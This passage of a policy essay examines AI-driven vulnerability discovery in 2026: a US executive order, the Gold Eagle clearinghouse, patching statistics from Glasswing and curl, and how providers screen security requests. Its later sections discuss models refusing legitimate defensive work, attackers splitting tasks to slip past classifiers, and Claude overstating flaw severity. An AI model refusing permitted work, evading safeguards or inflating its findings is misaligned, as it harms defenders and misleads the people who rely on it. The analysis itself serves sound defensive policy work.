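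Governments can pay for this work directly. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building digital twins of whole hospitals. Governments can also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which gives companies a reason to develop them.

In the last step, distribution, engineers would work inside a utility or hospital for a while, fit the tool to its systems, and teach the staff to supervise it. Ee and Kraprayoon mention a proposal for a national service programme that would train people for this and send them to organisations that cannot afford to hire them.

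Advocates of government-led distribution doubt that the market will get frontier AI to small utilities and hospitals. These are a fragmented group of customers with little money, so security vendors have few incentives to build products for them. AI companies don't know these organizations' systems well. Even if every hospital raised its salaries, training enough specialists could take years.

This is a convincing account of what trusted access leaves out, but the vaccine comparison makes the task look easier than it is. Warp Speed had billions of dollars in new funding and delivered the same few vaccines to everyone, whereas every utility has different equipment and would need someone to maintain the tool after the engineers leave. Building digital twins and training engineers would also probably take longer than open-weight models need to catch up with today's frontier, so the programme's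 main benefit would be to help hospitals and utilities respond faster to the generation of models after next.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, six days before that essay appeared. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses some of the same issues. It uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a government-set threshold.

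| Provision | Who is responsible | Due | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier access to security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", for state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 2 July | No dedicated funding |
| A clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches | Treasury, consulting CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others | 2 July | Companies take part voluntarily |
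| A test to decide which models count as covered | The NSA's director makes the decision | 1 August | The process is classified |
| Government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August | Developers may decline |
| Joint selection of the trusted partners by developers and the government | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August | The order gives no detailed criteria |

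The government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a developer finished a model and then waited the full month, companies like the Glasswing partners would start patching a month later, which is a substantial part of such a short head start. A developer could avoid most of the delay by giving the government access while still testing the model. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days.

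The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement for government approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer refuses to join, or if the government defines covered models too narrowly.

However, the government has other powers over AI companies. Ten days after the order, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of US export controls. A developer that saw this may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary request.

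Politicians disagree about whether to go further. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, and to make more use of defensive AI (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Two weeks earlier, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

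The first row of the table matters most for the water utility, and it is also the vaguest. It calls for CISA to issue directives and guidance that "facilitate access", but doesn't specify how many utilities CISA should reach or who would install the tools.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as participants, along with unnamed open-source partners and infrastructure companies. The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive vulnerabilities and decide which were most urgent.

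SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to join the initiative and had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. At the launch, the administration had not explained which agency would handle daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

Reports of flaws come in through VINCE, an existing system that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CERT/CC, the disclosure coordinator. AI-assisted software then analyses and ranks the reports, and the important ones go to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure to the vendor. Gold Eagle also tries to keep its participants from duplicating each other's scans, but it cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

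A month after the clearinghouse launched, most of the experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that it would help much with finding flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, said it could coordinate only the organisations that join. Other researchers will scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months.

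The experts disagreed about whether Gold Eagle should check that reported flaws are real. Moussouris thought such checks could spare maintainers many false or duplicate reports. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thought this problem was fading, because organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at recognising real flaws.

Industry has also started its own projects. The Linux Foundation created Akrites to coordinate disclosure, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell to supply fixes, and Chainguard has a project called Athena. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) adds that some states have begun initiatives. A researcher who finds a serious flaw now has several places to report it, which is part of the confusion a clearinghouse was supposed to remove. Some of Gold Eagle's critics work for companies that offer related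 services, but Moussouris, who advises organisations on disclosure, raised the same concern about overlap.

Gold Eagle got the most support for a simpler task, telling people about patches. The government knows which industries criminal gangs are attacking and what foreign spies are looking for. It could tell a water utility which few updates to install first, and suggest another way to protect an old controller that the utility can't patch. But Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that no central office can give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the same order of priorities and always be right, because they use their systems differently.

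Moussouris urged the government to record how quickly organisations were fixing flaws before Gold Eagle began, so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. It may have achieved something in private, but the public evidence is a launch statement and a description of how the system should work.

### A task force without CISA

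On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks and called it the "Super Intelligence Force". It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA had no visible role.

*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concerns that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. Congress gave CISA the job of telling operators about vulnerabilities, and the agency spent years building relationships with them. A new group in Washington can call the head of a large bank, but it probably lacks contacts at several thousand water utilities.

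The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that members considered letting operators disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. That would help a hospital whose lawyers advise against disclosure. But a 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information was due to expire in December, which could have left operators with less protection.

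CISA was weak before the task force existed. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted a source saying that the agency had lost resources and lacked leadership. CISA had also played a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration should restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships instead of creating a replacement.

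CISA helps run Gold Eagle, and the June order makes it responsible for getting tools to small operators. The administration has therefore given the hardest part of distribution to an agency that it has cut back and left out of its main AI group. Restoring CISA would probably do more to reach rural hospitals than creating another committee.

### Allied governments

The order does not address access for allies. Its trusted partners could include foreign organisations, but the order does not require the government to consider any. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a shared warning in June, the same month as the order, but the warning does not give a Canadian hospital, for example, access to an American model.

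European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, have so far depended on the companies to grant them access, which can disappear quickly. After Washington ordered in June that foreign nationals be barred from Mythos, any European government that relied on the model had good reason to want a guarantee from the US as well as a contract with Anthropic.

Ee and Kraprayoon favour extending access to allies, partly because much of the world's important digital infrastructure is outside the US. They argue that allies will also need the adapted tools and the visiting engineers. This would be expensive, and American taxpayers may ask why their government should protect a Portuguese water company before one in Ohio. Spending on shared software is easier to justify, since a patch made in Portugal also protects Americans who use the same software.

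Allies can do some of the work themselves. The British government's month-long trial on its own public code was a small example of government-led distribution. However, the public bodies involved had technical teams that could check the results and make the fixes, and a small utility has no such team.

### Money and competence

The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing budgets, and that Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. If that doesn't change, Gold Eagle will compete for funds with its agencies' other work. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks and pension funds help pay for a larger programme, since they would lose money if attacks disrupted the wider economy.

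Treasury is an unusual choice to lead. It already works with large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris argues that disclosure depends on trust that researchers have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. A commentary in CyberScoop warned in July that the clearinghouse could collect information and then stall on the hard part, as a committee might. In November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up.

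The government also has to protect whatever it collects. A database of serious unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, who could break into one system instead of a thousand companies. Moussouris points out that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime, took some of its systems offline in November after a cyber incident. That incident had no known connection to Gold Eagle, but these are the two agencies that would have to persuade vendors to trust them with unpatched flaws. They could reduce the danger by keeping as little detail as possible and deleting it once a patch is out.

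### Secrecy and the choice of partners

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the tests that decide whether a model is dangerous could help a developer game them. But the government has also kept the rules for cooperation private. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, will see the details of the voluntary review process. A hospital therefore cannot find out how the government and a developer would choose early users, or what it would have to do to qualify.

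There is a good argument for involving the government in deciding which country's power grid or which bank gets protection first. This is a political decision, and voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic. But they can hold the government accountable only if they can see what it decided and why. Anthropic at least publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants try again. The June order provides no way to appeal and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

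A government could also reward its friends or punish companies that have annoyed it. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* notes that Anthropic promised to cooperate with the clearinghouse just after its dispute with the administration over export controls. The timing does not prove that anyone applied pressure, and Anthropic had its own reasons to support better patching. But a company in that position would find it hard to object if officials proposed a questionable partner. Publishing the criteria and a list of partners, except for the few that need to stay anonymous, would make favouritism easier to spot.

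### Flaws that a government might keep

Intelligence agencies use undisclosed vulnerabilities to spy on foreign targets, so they sometimes have a reason not to report those they find. The US has an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh that use against the risk to everyone who runs the software. In 2017, hackers leaked an attack tool that the NSA had built around a flaw in Windows. Other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

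The June order makes this concern more pressing. Treasury consults the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the NSA may be among the agencies that can use a covered model for up to 30 days before outside defenders can. With a strong model, it could find many flaws in that time. The order does not require agencies to report these flaws to the vendors, nor does it tell agencies to keep them secret.

Flaws that outsiders submit to Gold Eagle are probably at less risk of being withheld from vendors than flaws that the government finds itself. CERT/CC exists to get reports to vendors, and a researcher who hears nothing can contact the vendor directly. When an agency finds a flaw itself, no outsider knows about the discovery, so no one outside can check that the vendor was told.

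AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because somebody else is now more likely to find it. Congress could set a deadline for agencies to report every flaw they find with early access, and allow exceptions only with a senior official's written approval.

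## Whether defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them

Every proposal for getting AI to defenders depends on flaws being fixed early if they are found early. In 2026, this has been truer of large software companies than of open-source projects. The companies have released far more patches than usual, while the few maintainers of an open-source project may receive dozens of reports in one morning. In both cases, a patch protects only the users who install it.

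### One flaw from discovery to installation

In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic found a serious flaw in curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that is built into many other products. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could have used the flaw to run code on a machine that connected to it. The dates below come from *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts by curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg.

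| Step | The curl flaw | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The researcher used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source code | Much faster |
| Validation | The report included a working demonstration, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours | AI now builds most demonstrations, but people still judge how serious a flaw is |
| Private report | 15 September | AI writes the reports, often at great length |
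| Fix | Ready for the October release | AI often proposes a patch, which people usually have to rework |
| Release | 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned | Little |
| Installation | From 14 October, whenever each user gets round to it | Little |

curl released a fix 29 days after the flaw was reported, which was fast for the project. The team normally publishes a new version every eight weeks but cut that to six. It could have moved faster but didn't want to introduce new mistakes by rushing. The same release fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

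The team warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance. Everyone else, including any attackers watching, learned the details on 14 October. Once a flaw is public, attackers tend to be quicker than defenders. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Moody's found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

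These figures cover different sets of flaws, and all three exclude the great majority of flaws, which are never exploited. But three months is so much longer than a week that the mismatch is probably real. AI has sped up the steps that lead to a fix, but much of the danger comes after the fix is released.

### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by May, but outsiders can't tell how many they have fixed, because companies often patch their own products quietly. The examples Anthropic gave in May are encouraging. Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

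The open-source results are easier to check, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
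| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they knew about. That was twice the share in May, when they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. The share was still small for a programme that was seven months old.

Most of the candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer. People check many of them first, which Anthropic calls the "rate limiting step". Anthropic also has a backlog of flaws that it or its partner firms have confirmed but have not yet had the capacity to report. A large part of the delay therefore comes before maintainers can act.

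### VulnCheck's review

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, published on 9 November 2026, he counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but had no recorded fix, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

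The count of 217 fixed flaws is too low. It covers only ledger entries marked "fixed", while the count of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, according to *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two sets of figures (Cornelißen, 2026). The larger count was 421 in Garrity's own September review, so maintainers patched about 208 flaws in the two months for which VulnCheck counted 15. VulnCheck also found 442 published CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) that credit Anthropic. Software makers usually publish such a record along with a fix, which also suggests that more than 217 flaws have been fixed.

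VulnCheck compares the number of fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the record look even worse. Most of those findings are unchecked candidates, and some will turn out not to be flaws. More than half of the reports had also gone out since early September, so many maintainers had only a few weeks to respond.

The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are repeat entries for flaws Anthropic had already recorded, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Garrity instead treats them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. The repeats are still annoying for maintainers, because Anthropic had already sent out many of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides better evidence for Garrity's worry, having found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

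The same review found that Claude exaggerates how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it, so even an accurate figure may reveal little about how useful the reports are. Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

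Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement. But VulnCheck's numbers match those Anthropic published, and VulnCheck's main complaint is fair. Fixes are well behind discoveries, and maintainers are doing more of the checking.

### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

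The same surge is visible across the software industry. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 records in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. CVE.ICU's total implies that the monthly rate has since more than doubled.

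Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Glasswing's direct contribution is small, since the 442 records that credit Anthropic are about 0.5% of the total. Some of the growth is administrative. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported in June that GitHub and VulnCheck had been adding old flaws to the catalogue, and more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The 66,000 forecast was already too low by a third before the year ended.

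A rising count of CVE records can be good news, because software makers often publish a record on the day they release the fix, as curl does. By mid-May, records for Chrome were up 563% on the year before and Mozilla's were up 157%, according to Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* (2026). Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox update themselves on most people's machines, so the fixes probably made their users safer.

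Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). This is the clearest evidence that a company with enough engineers can turn AI's findings into patches on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many flaws Microsoft still has to fix. Wilson (2026) also warns in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of fixes in an update is a poor guide to risk, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

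A single Microsoft update can contain hundreds of fixes, so customers don't have to install all 1,400 separately. But a bigger update changes more code at once, which gives a cautious customer, such as a hospital, more to test before installing it.

### What a steady 1.4% means

VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has stayed stable. If the share has held while the total grew from 48,150 to 100,222 in a year, the number of exploited flaws has risen from about 670 to about 1,400, and defenders have about twice as many emergencies.

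Most other counts also rose, though by different amounts. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google found the number of exploitations had almost doubled. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. But Help Net Security reported in June that the number of flaws needing urgent action was flat. The later figures are more relevant because most of the year's surge came after June, so a real increase of roughly 50% to 100% seems likely.

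The percentage is less reliable than it looks. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because the number of records rises whenever more organisations start filing them. Attackers also keep exploiting flaws long after publication. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports VulnCheck's early count for 2025 as 422 exploited flaws, or 1%. If that share later rose as more attacks came to light, the 2026 figure may rise too.

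The 1.4% figure also can't show how many flaws defenders fixed before anyone exploited them, and the case for early access depends on that number. The other 98.6% includes flaws that maintainers patched in time, flaws that no attacker would ever have bothered with, and flaws that attackers are using without anyone having noticed. The figure doesn't reflect how many victims each exploited flaw had either, and a single flaw in a popular product can do more harm than fifty in obscure ones.

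Anthropic's results are ambiguous in this way. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Glasswing's discoveries matter less than Anthropic suggested. But maintainers may also have fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, one would expect about six exploited flaws, and the difference could be partly chance.

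A better test would follow a large set of AI-found flaws and record when each became public, when the fix came out, when half of users had installed it, and when the first attack occurred. Anthropic's ledger covers the first part. Outsiders have little data on installation, and Anthropic notes that a released patch may not have reached many users.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

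AI-written bug reports used to be mostly a nuisance. The curl project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real flaws, in January because checking worthless AI-generated reports had become unsustainable, according to SoftwareSeni's *curl bug bounty shutdown and the open source incidents*. The bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to the security company AISLE. Intel has also stopped paying bounties, Risky Business reported, though a company of that size may have had other reasons.

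The worthless reports have since almost disappeared. Stenberg writes that curl now has a harder problem, a large volume of mostly accurate reports. Hundreds arrived within a few months, and AI played some part in every one. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) credits AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

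On 5 November, after curl had joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's system emailed the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. When VulnCheck's review came out, the project had published 34 of the reports. The maintainers had rejected 19 of these, confirmed six and not yet assessed the other nine. They later concluded that five of the 45 were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

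Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security problem. A maintainer has to read each report to tell which kind it is, and AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines. Many of the problems arise only with combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to choose. Stenberg said that the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial, although the same service had found September's serious flaw.

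The maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports. They felt relieved within days and went back to features and documentation they had been neglecting. When the break ended, Stenberg knew of no harm from it, but he said it was too early to be sure.

### New rules for reporting flaws

curl has also changed what it keeps secret. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it handles only high and critical ones privately. More than 90% of its reports in recent years fell below high. This departs from the usual secrecy of coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

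Stenberg accepts that handling minor flaws in public gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but it also lets anyone help judge a report, write the fix or check it. Researchers already used AI tools to look for similar mistakes near curl's fixes as soon as they came out, and now they can do so before the release. This approach would be reckless for serious flaws, because an open-weight model has turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks. It is reasonable for minor ones, because exhausted maintainers may otherwise stop looking at reports altogether.

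By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 1,862 flaws to maintainers after an outside security firm reproduced each one, judged its severity and wrote the report. It had sent another 3,225 directly, without this check. Projects that join OSS Scanner get their findings straight away, also without outside review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. The service gets flaws to maintainers sooner by giving them the reviewing that Anthropic could not keep up with. This is fair, since they volunteer for it, but it doesn't remove the backlog.

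The CVE system is also under strain. By mid-May, GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects, had issued nearly six times as many as a year earlier. curl issues its own and in exchange must follow the CVE programme's rules, which require a response to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg still took the July break, relying on the programme to step in if there was an emergency, but none occurred.

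curl can't simply refuse to number trivial flaws. If it turns down a genuine vulnerability, the person who reported it can appeal and get a number from somebody else. Every new number then creates work for the thousands of organisations that check whether they are affected. Severity ratings help them sort the list, but Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to look also at whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed, and what a break-in would cost.

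### Ready-made patches and paid help

A patch sent with a bug report can save a maintainer time. Some of the patches Anthropic sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Stenberg thinks even an imperfect patch helps the team understand the problem. Eleven of the bugs from November's batch were still unfixed when he wrote about it.

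Maintainers accept patches more often when an expert has checked them first, as in OpenAI's Patch the Planet, where they have accepted 69% of patches. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that tests each finding and attaches proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 open-source projects. Similarly, AISLE's experts reported 12 zero-days in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with no invalid reports, according to SoftwareSeni.

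These projects are much smaller than Anthropic's, and people who profit from such work supplied some of the figures. But they all suggest that the scarce resource is the time experts spend on a report before it goes out. A company that scans its own code has such experts on its staff. Anthropic reported in June that many of Glasswing's partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. These checks keep some flaws from reaching users.

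Volunteers find it harder to get paid for this work. Some curl maintainers sell support contracts, and they kept serving those customers during the July break. A company worried about missing a fix could have signed up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that curl's commercial users were not worried. The episode also suggests that maintainers can't count on commercial users to pay voluntarily for the extra work, even when it protects their products.

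### What attackers have gained

Attackers use the same tools, and how much they gain depends largely on how skilled they already were. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected attackers' conversations with AI models from logs the attackers had left on computers. Some attackers used AI to write malware, some to run larger criminal operations, and some to look for vulnerabilities.

One novice, who seemed to already control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model built a working tool, but the novice barely understood it and kept needing help when it broke. Another person knew a lot about sending bulk email but little about programming. AI built that person a large mailing system, but much of its later work was repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. The most skilled attackers did far better, and some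 assembled series of zero-days to disclose or sell.

If skill matters this much, AI has so far done more to speed up capable attackers than to turn beginners into experts. The added risk is therefore smaller for a small business whose main threat is unskilled criminals than for anyone a skilled group already wants to attack, because that group can now try more flaws against more targets.

Attackers also have to sort through many useless postings. VulnCheck reviews publicly posted exploit code, and by mid-August it had examined more than 17,800 samples and write-ups, 87% of its total for 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a major flaw becomes public, and that many postings contain no exploit. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher as saying in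 July that AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them.

That was before most of the year's surge, and before capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 were available. Talos could also study only attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind, so its sample is missing the most careful ones, who are probably among those who gain the most from AI.

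## Whether providers can tell a defender from an attacker

The skilled attackers who gain most from AI are probably also the best at passing for security professionals. A provider that wants to help defenders without helping these attackers can judge each request or vet the person who sends it, and Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

### Judging the request and vetting the person

A provider can screen requests with the model's trained refusals or a separate classifier. This works even when the provider knows nothing about the user, and it can also stop a trusted user who asks for something clearly harmful. It fails when a defender and an attacker would write the same request, as with the question about the online shop's order page.

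An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless. So OpenAI also assesses the risk of whole operations across sessions, accounts and products, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A long attack gives the provider more chances to notice it, but only if the provider can tell that the steps belong together.

Vetting gives the provider information that a request to the model doesn't contain, such as the user's name, employer and reason for wanting access. But the approval may last for months, and in that time the user could change jobs, have a password stolen or decide to misuse the model.

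OpenAI also uses what it knows about an account to be stricter. For accounts it considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally help with. This is sensible if OpenAI has identified the right accounts, but a defender it wrongly labels as risky would lose help with most of this work.

### A worked example

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when attackers are rare. The figures in this example are invented because no real ones are public.

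Suppose a provider receives a million security requests from the public, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 9,500 malicious requests and 19,800 legitimate ones, so only about a third of the requests it blocks are malicious.

Now suppose vetted users send another million requests, and only 0.1% are malicious. With the same accuracy as before, the classifier blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. Because malicious requests are much rarer in this group, more than 95% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

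The provider could switch to a looser filter that catches only 60% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks just 0.1% of good ones.

| Users and filter | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests answered | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, strict filter | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 |
| Public, looser filter | 6,000 | 4,000 | 990 |
| Vetted users, strict filter | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
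| Vetted users, looser filter | 600 | 400 | 999 |

For each extra malicious request it lets through, the looser filter also lets through about five more good requests from the public, or about 54 more from vetted users. If answering a malicious request does 20 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the provider should loosen the filter for vetted users but not for the public. If it does a thousand times as much harm, the provider should keep the strict filter for both groups. This is a good reason to block a few especially dangerous activities even for vetted users, as OpenAI does with malware deployment.

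The looser filter still lets through 400 malicious requests from vetted users. Each could do more damage than a request from the public, because vetted users often have a more capable model. The example also assumes that vetting reduces the share of malicious requests to a tenth. The actual reduction might be larger, or it might be smaller if attackers target vetted accounts to get the best models.

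A single attacker may send hundreds of requests, and the provider can stop them all by closing one account. This is one of the provider's main advantages, and counting requests leaves it out. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 focus on making malicious use harder at scale. That is a more realistic aim than catching every bad request.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

The best independent figures come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for the one the study calls safety-focused.

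A false-refusal rate of 12.2% is about six times the rate in the worked example. At that rate, a provider would wrongly block about 121,000 of the public's good requests instead of 19,800.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The difference persisted even when users explicitly said that they had permission. A claim of permission that can't be checked is weak evidence of a user's intent, but so is the vocabulary, because defenders need the same words to describe what they are defending against.

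People in a competition probably ask about attacks more often than an ordinary IT department does, so 12.2% may be too high for routine work. It may be too low for someone investigating a break-in, whose requests are full of the attacker's own commands, as Hugging Face's were. The study came out in March 2026, and providers have since changed their models and safeguards.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that vetting removes most refusals of ordinary defensive work. OpenAI reports that with Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both completed 100% of the test tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Blue completed almost none of the attack-like requests in August's test, so OpenAI seems to have separated the two kinds of work fairly well. But OpenAI chose the tasks itself, and finding and patching flaws is different from reconstructing an intrusion.

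Less information is available about refusals in everyday use. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, says the company expects its safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, though they may occasionally flag legitimate research. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that they sometimes flag activity unrelated to security. Safeguards that affect little of the overall traffic could still affect a large portion of a security team's requests.

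### Why misuse is harder to count

A provider may hear about refusals from defenders who complain, but attackers who get useful answers have good reason to keep quiet. The provider can therefore count only the misuse it recognises. A low count could mean that few people misuse the model or that the monitoring misses most of those who do.

Companies test their safeguards by having people or other models play the attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt in a series, and it did better than earlier models. Such tests can show that misuse has become harder, but not how many real users attempt it or succeed.

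According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, the precautions OpenAI has added for GPT-6 Cyber include stricter identity and account security requirements, more monitoring, and more frequent checks with OpenAI when someone asks for high-risk work. These precautions are reasonable for such a powerful model, but outsiders can't judge whether they work without knowing how much misuse they have caught and how much they have missed.

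### The limits of vetting

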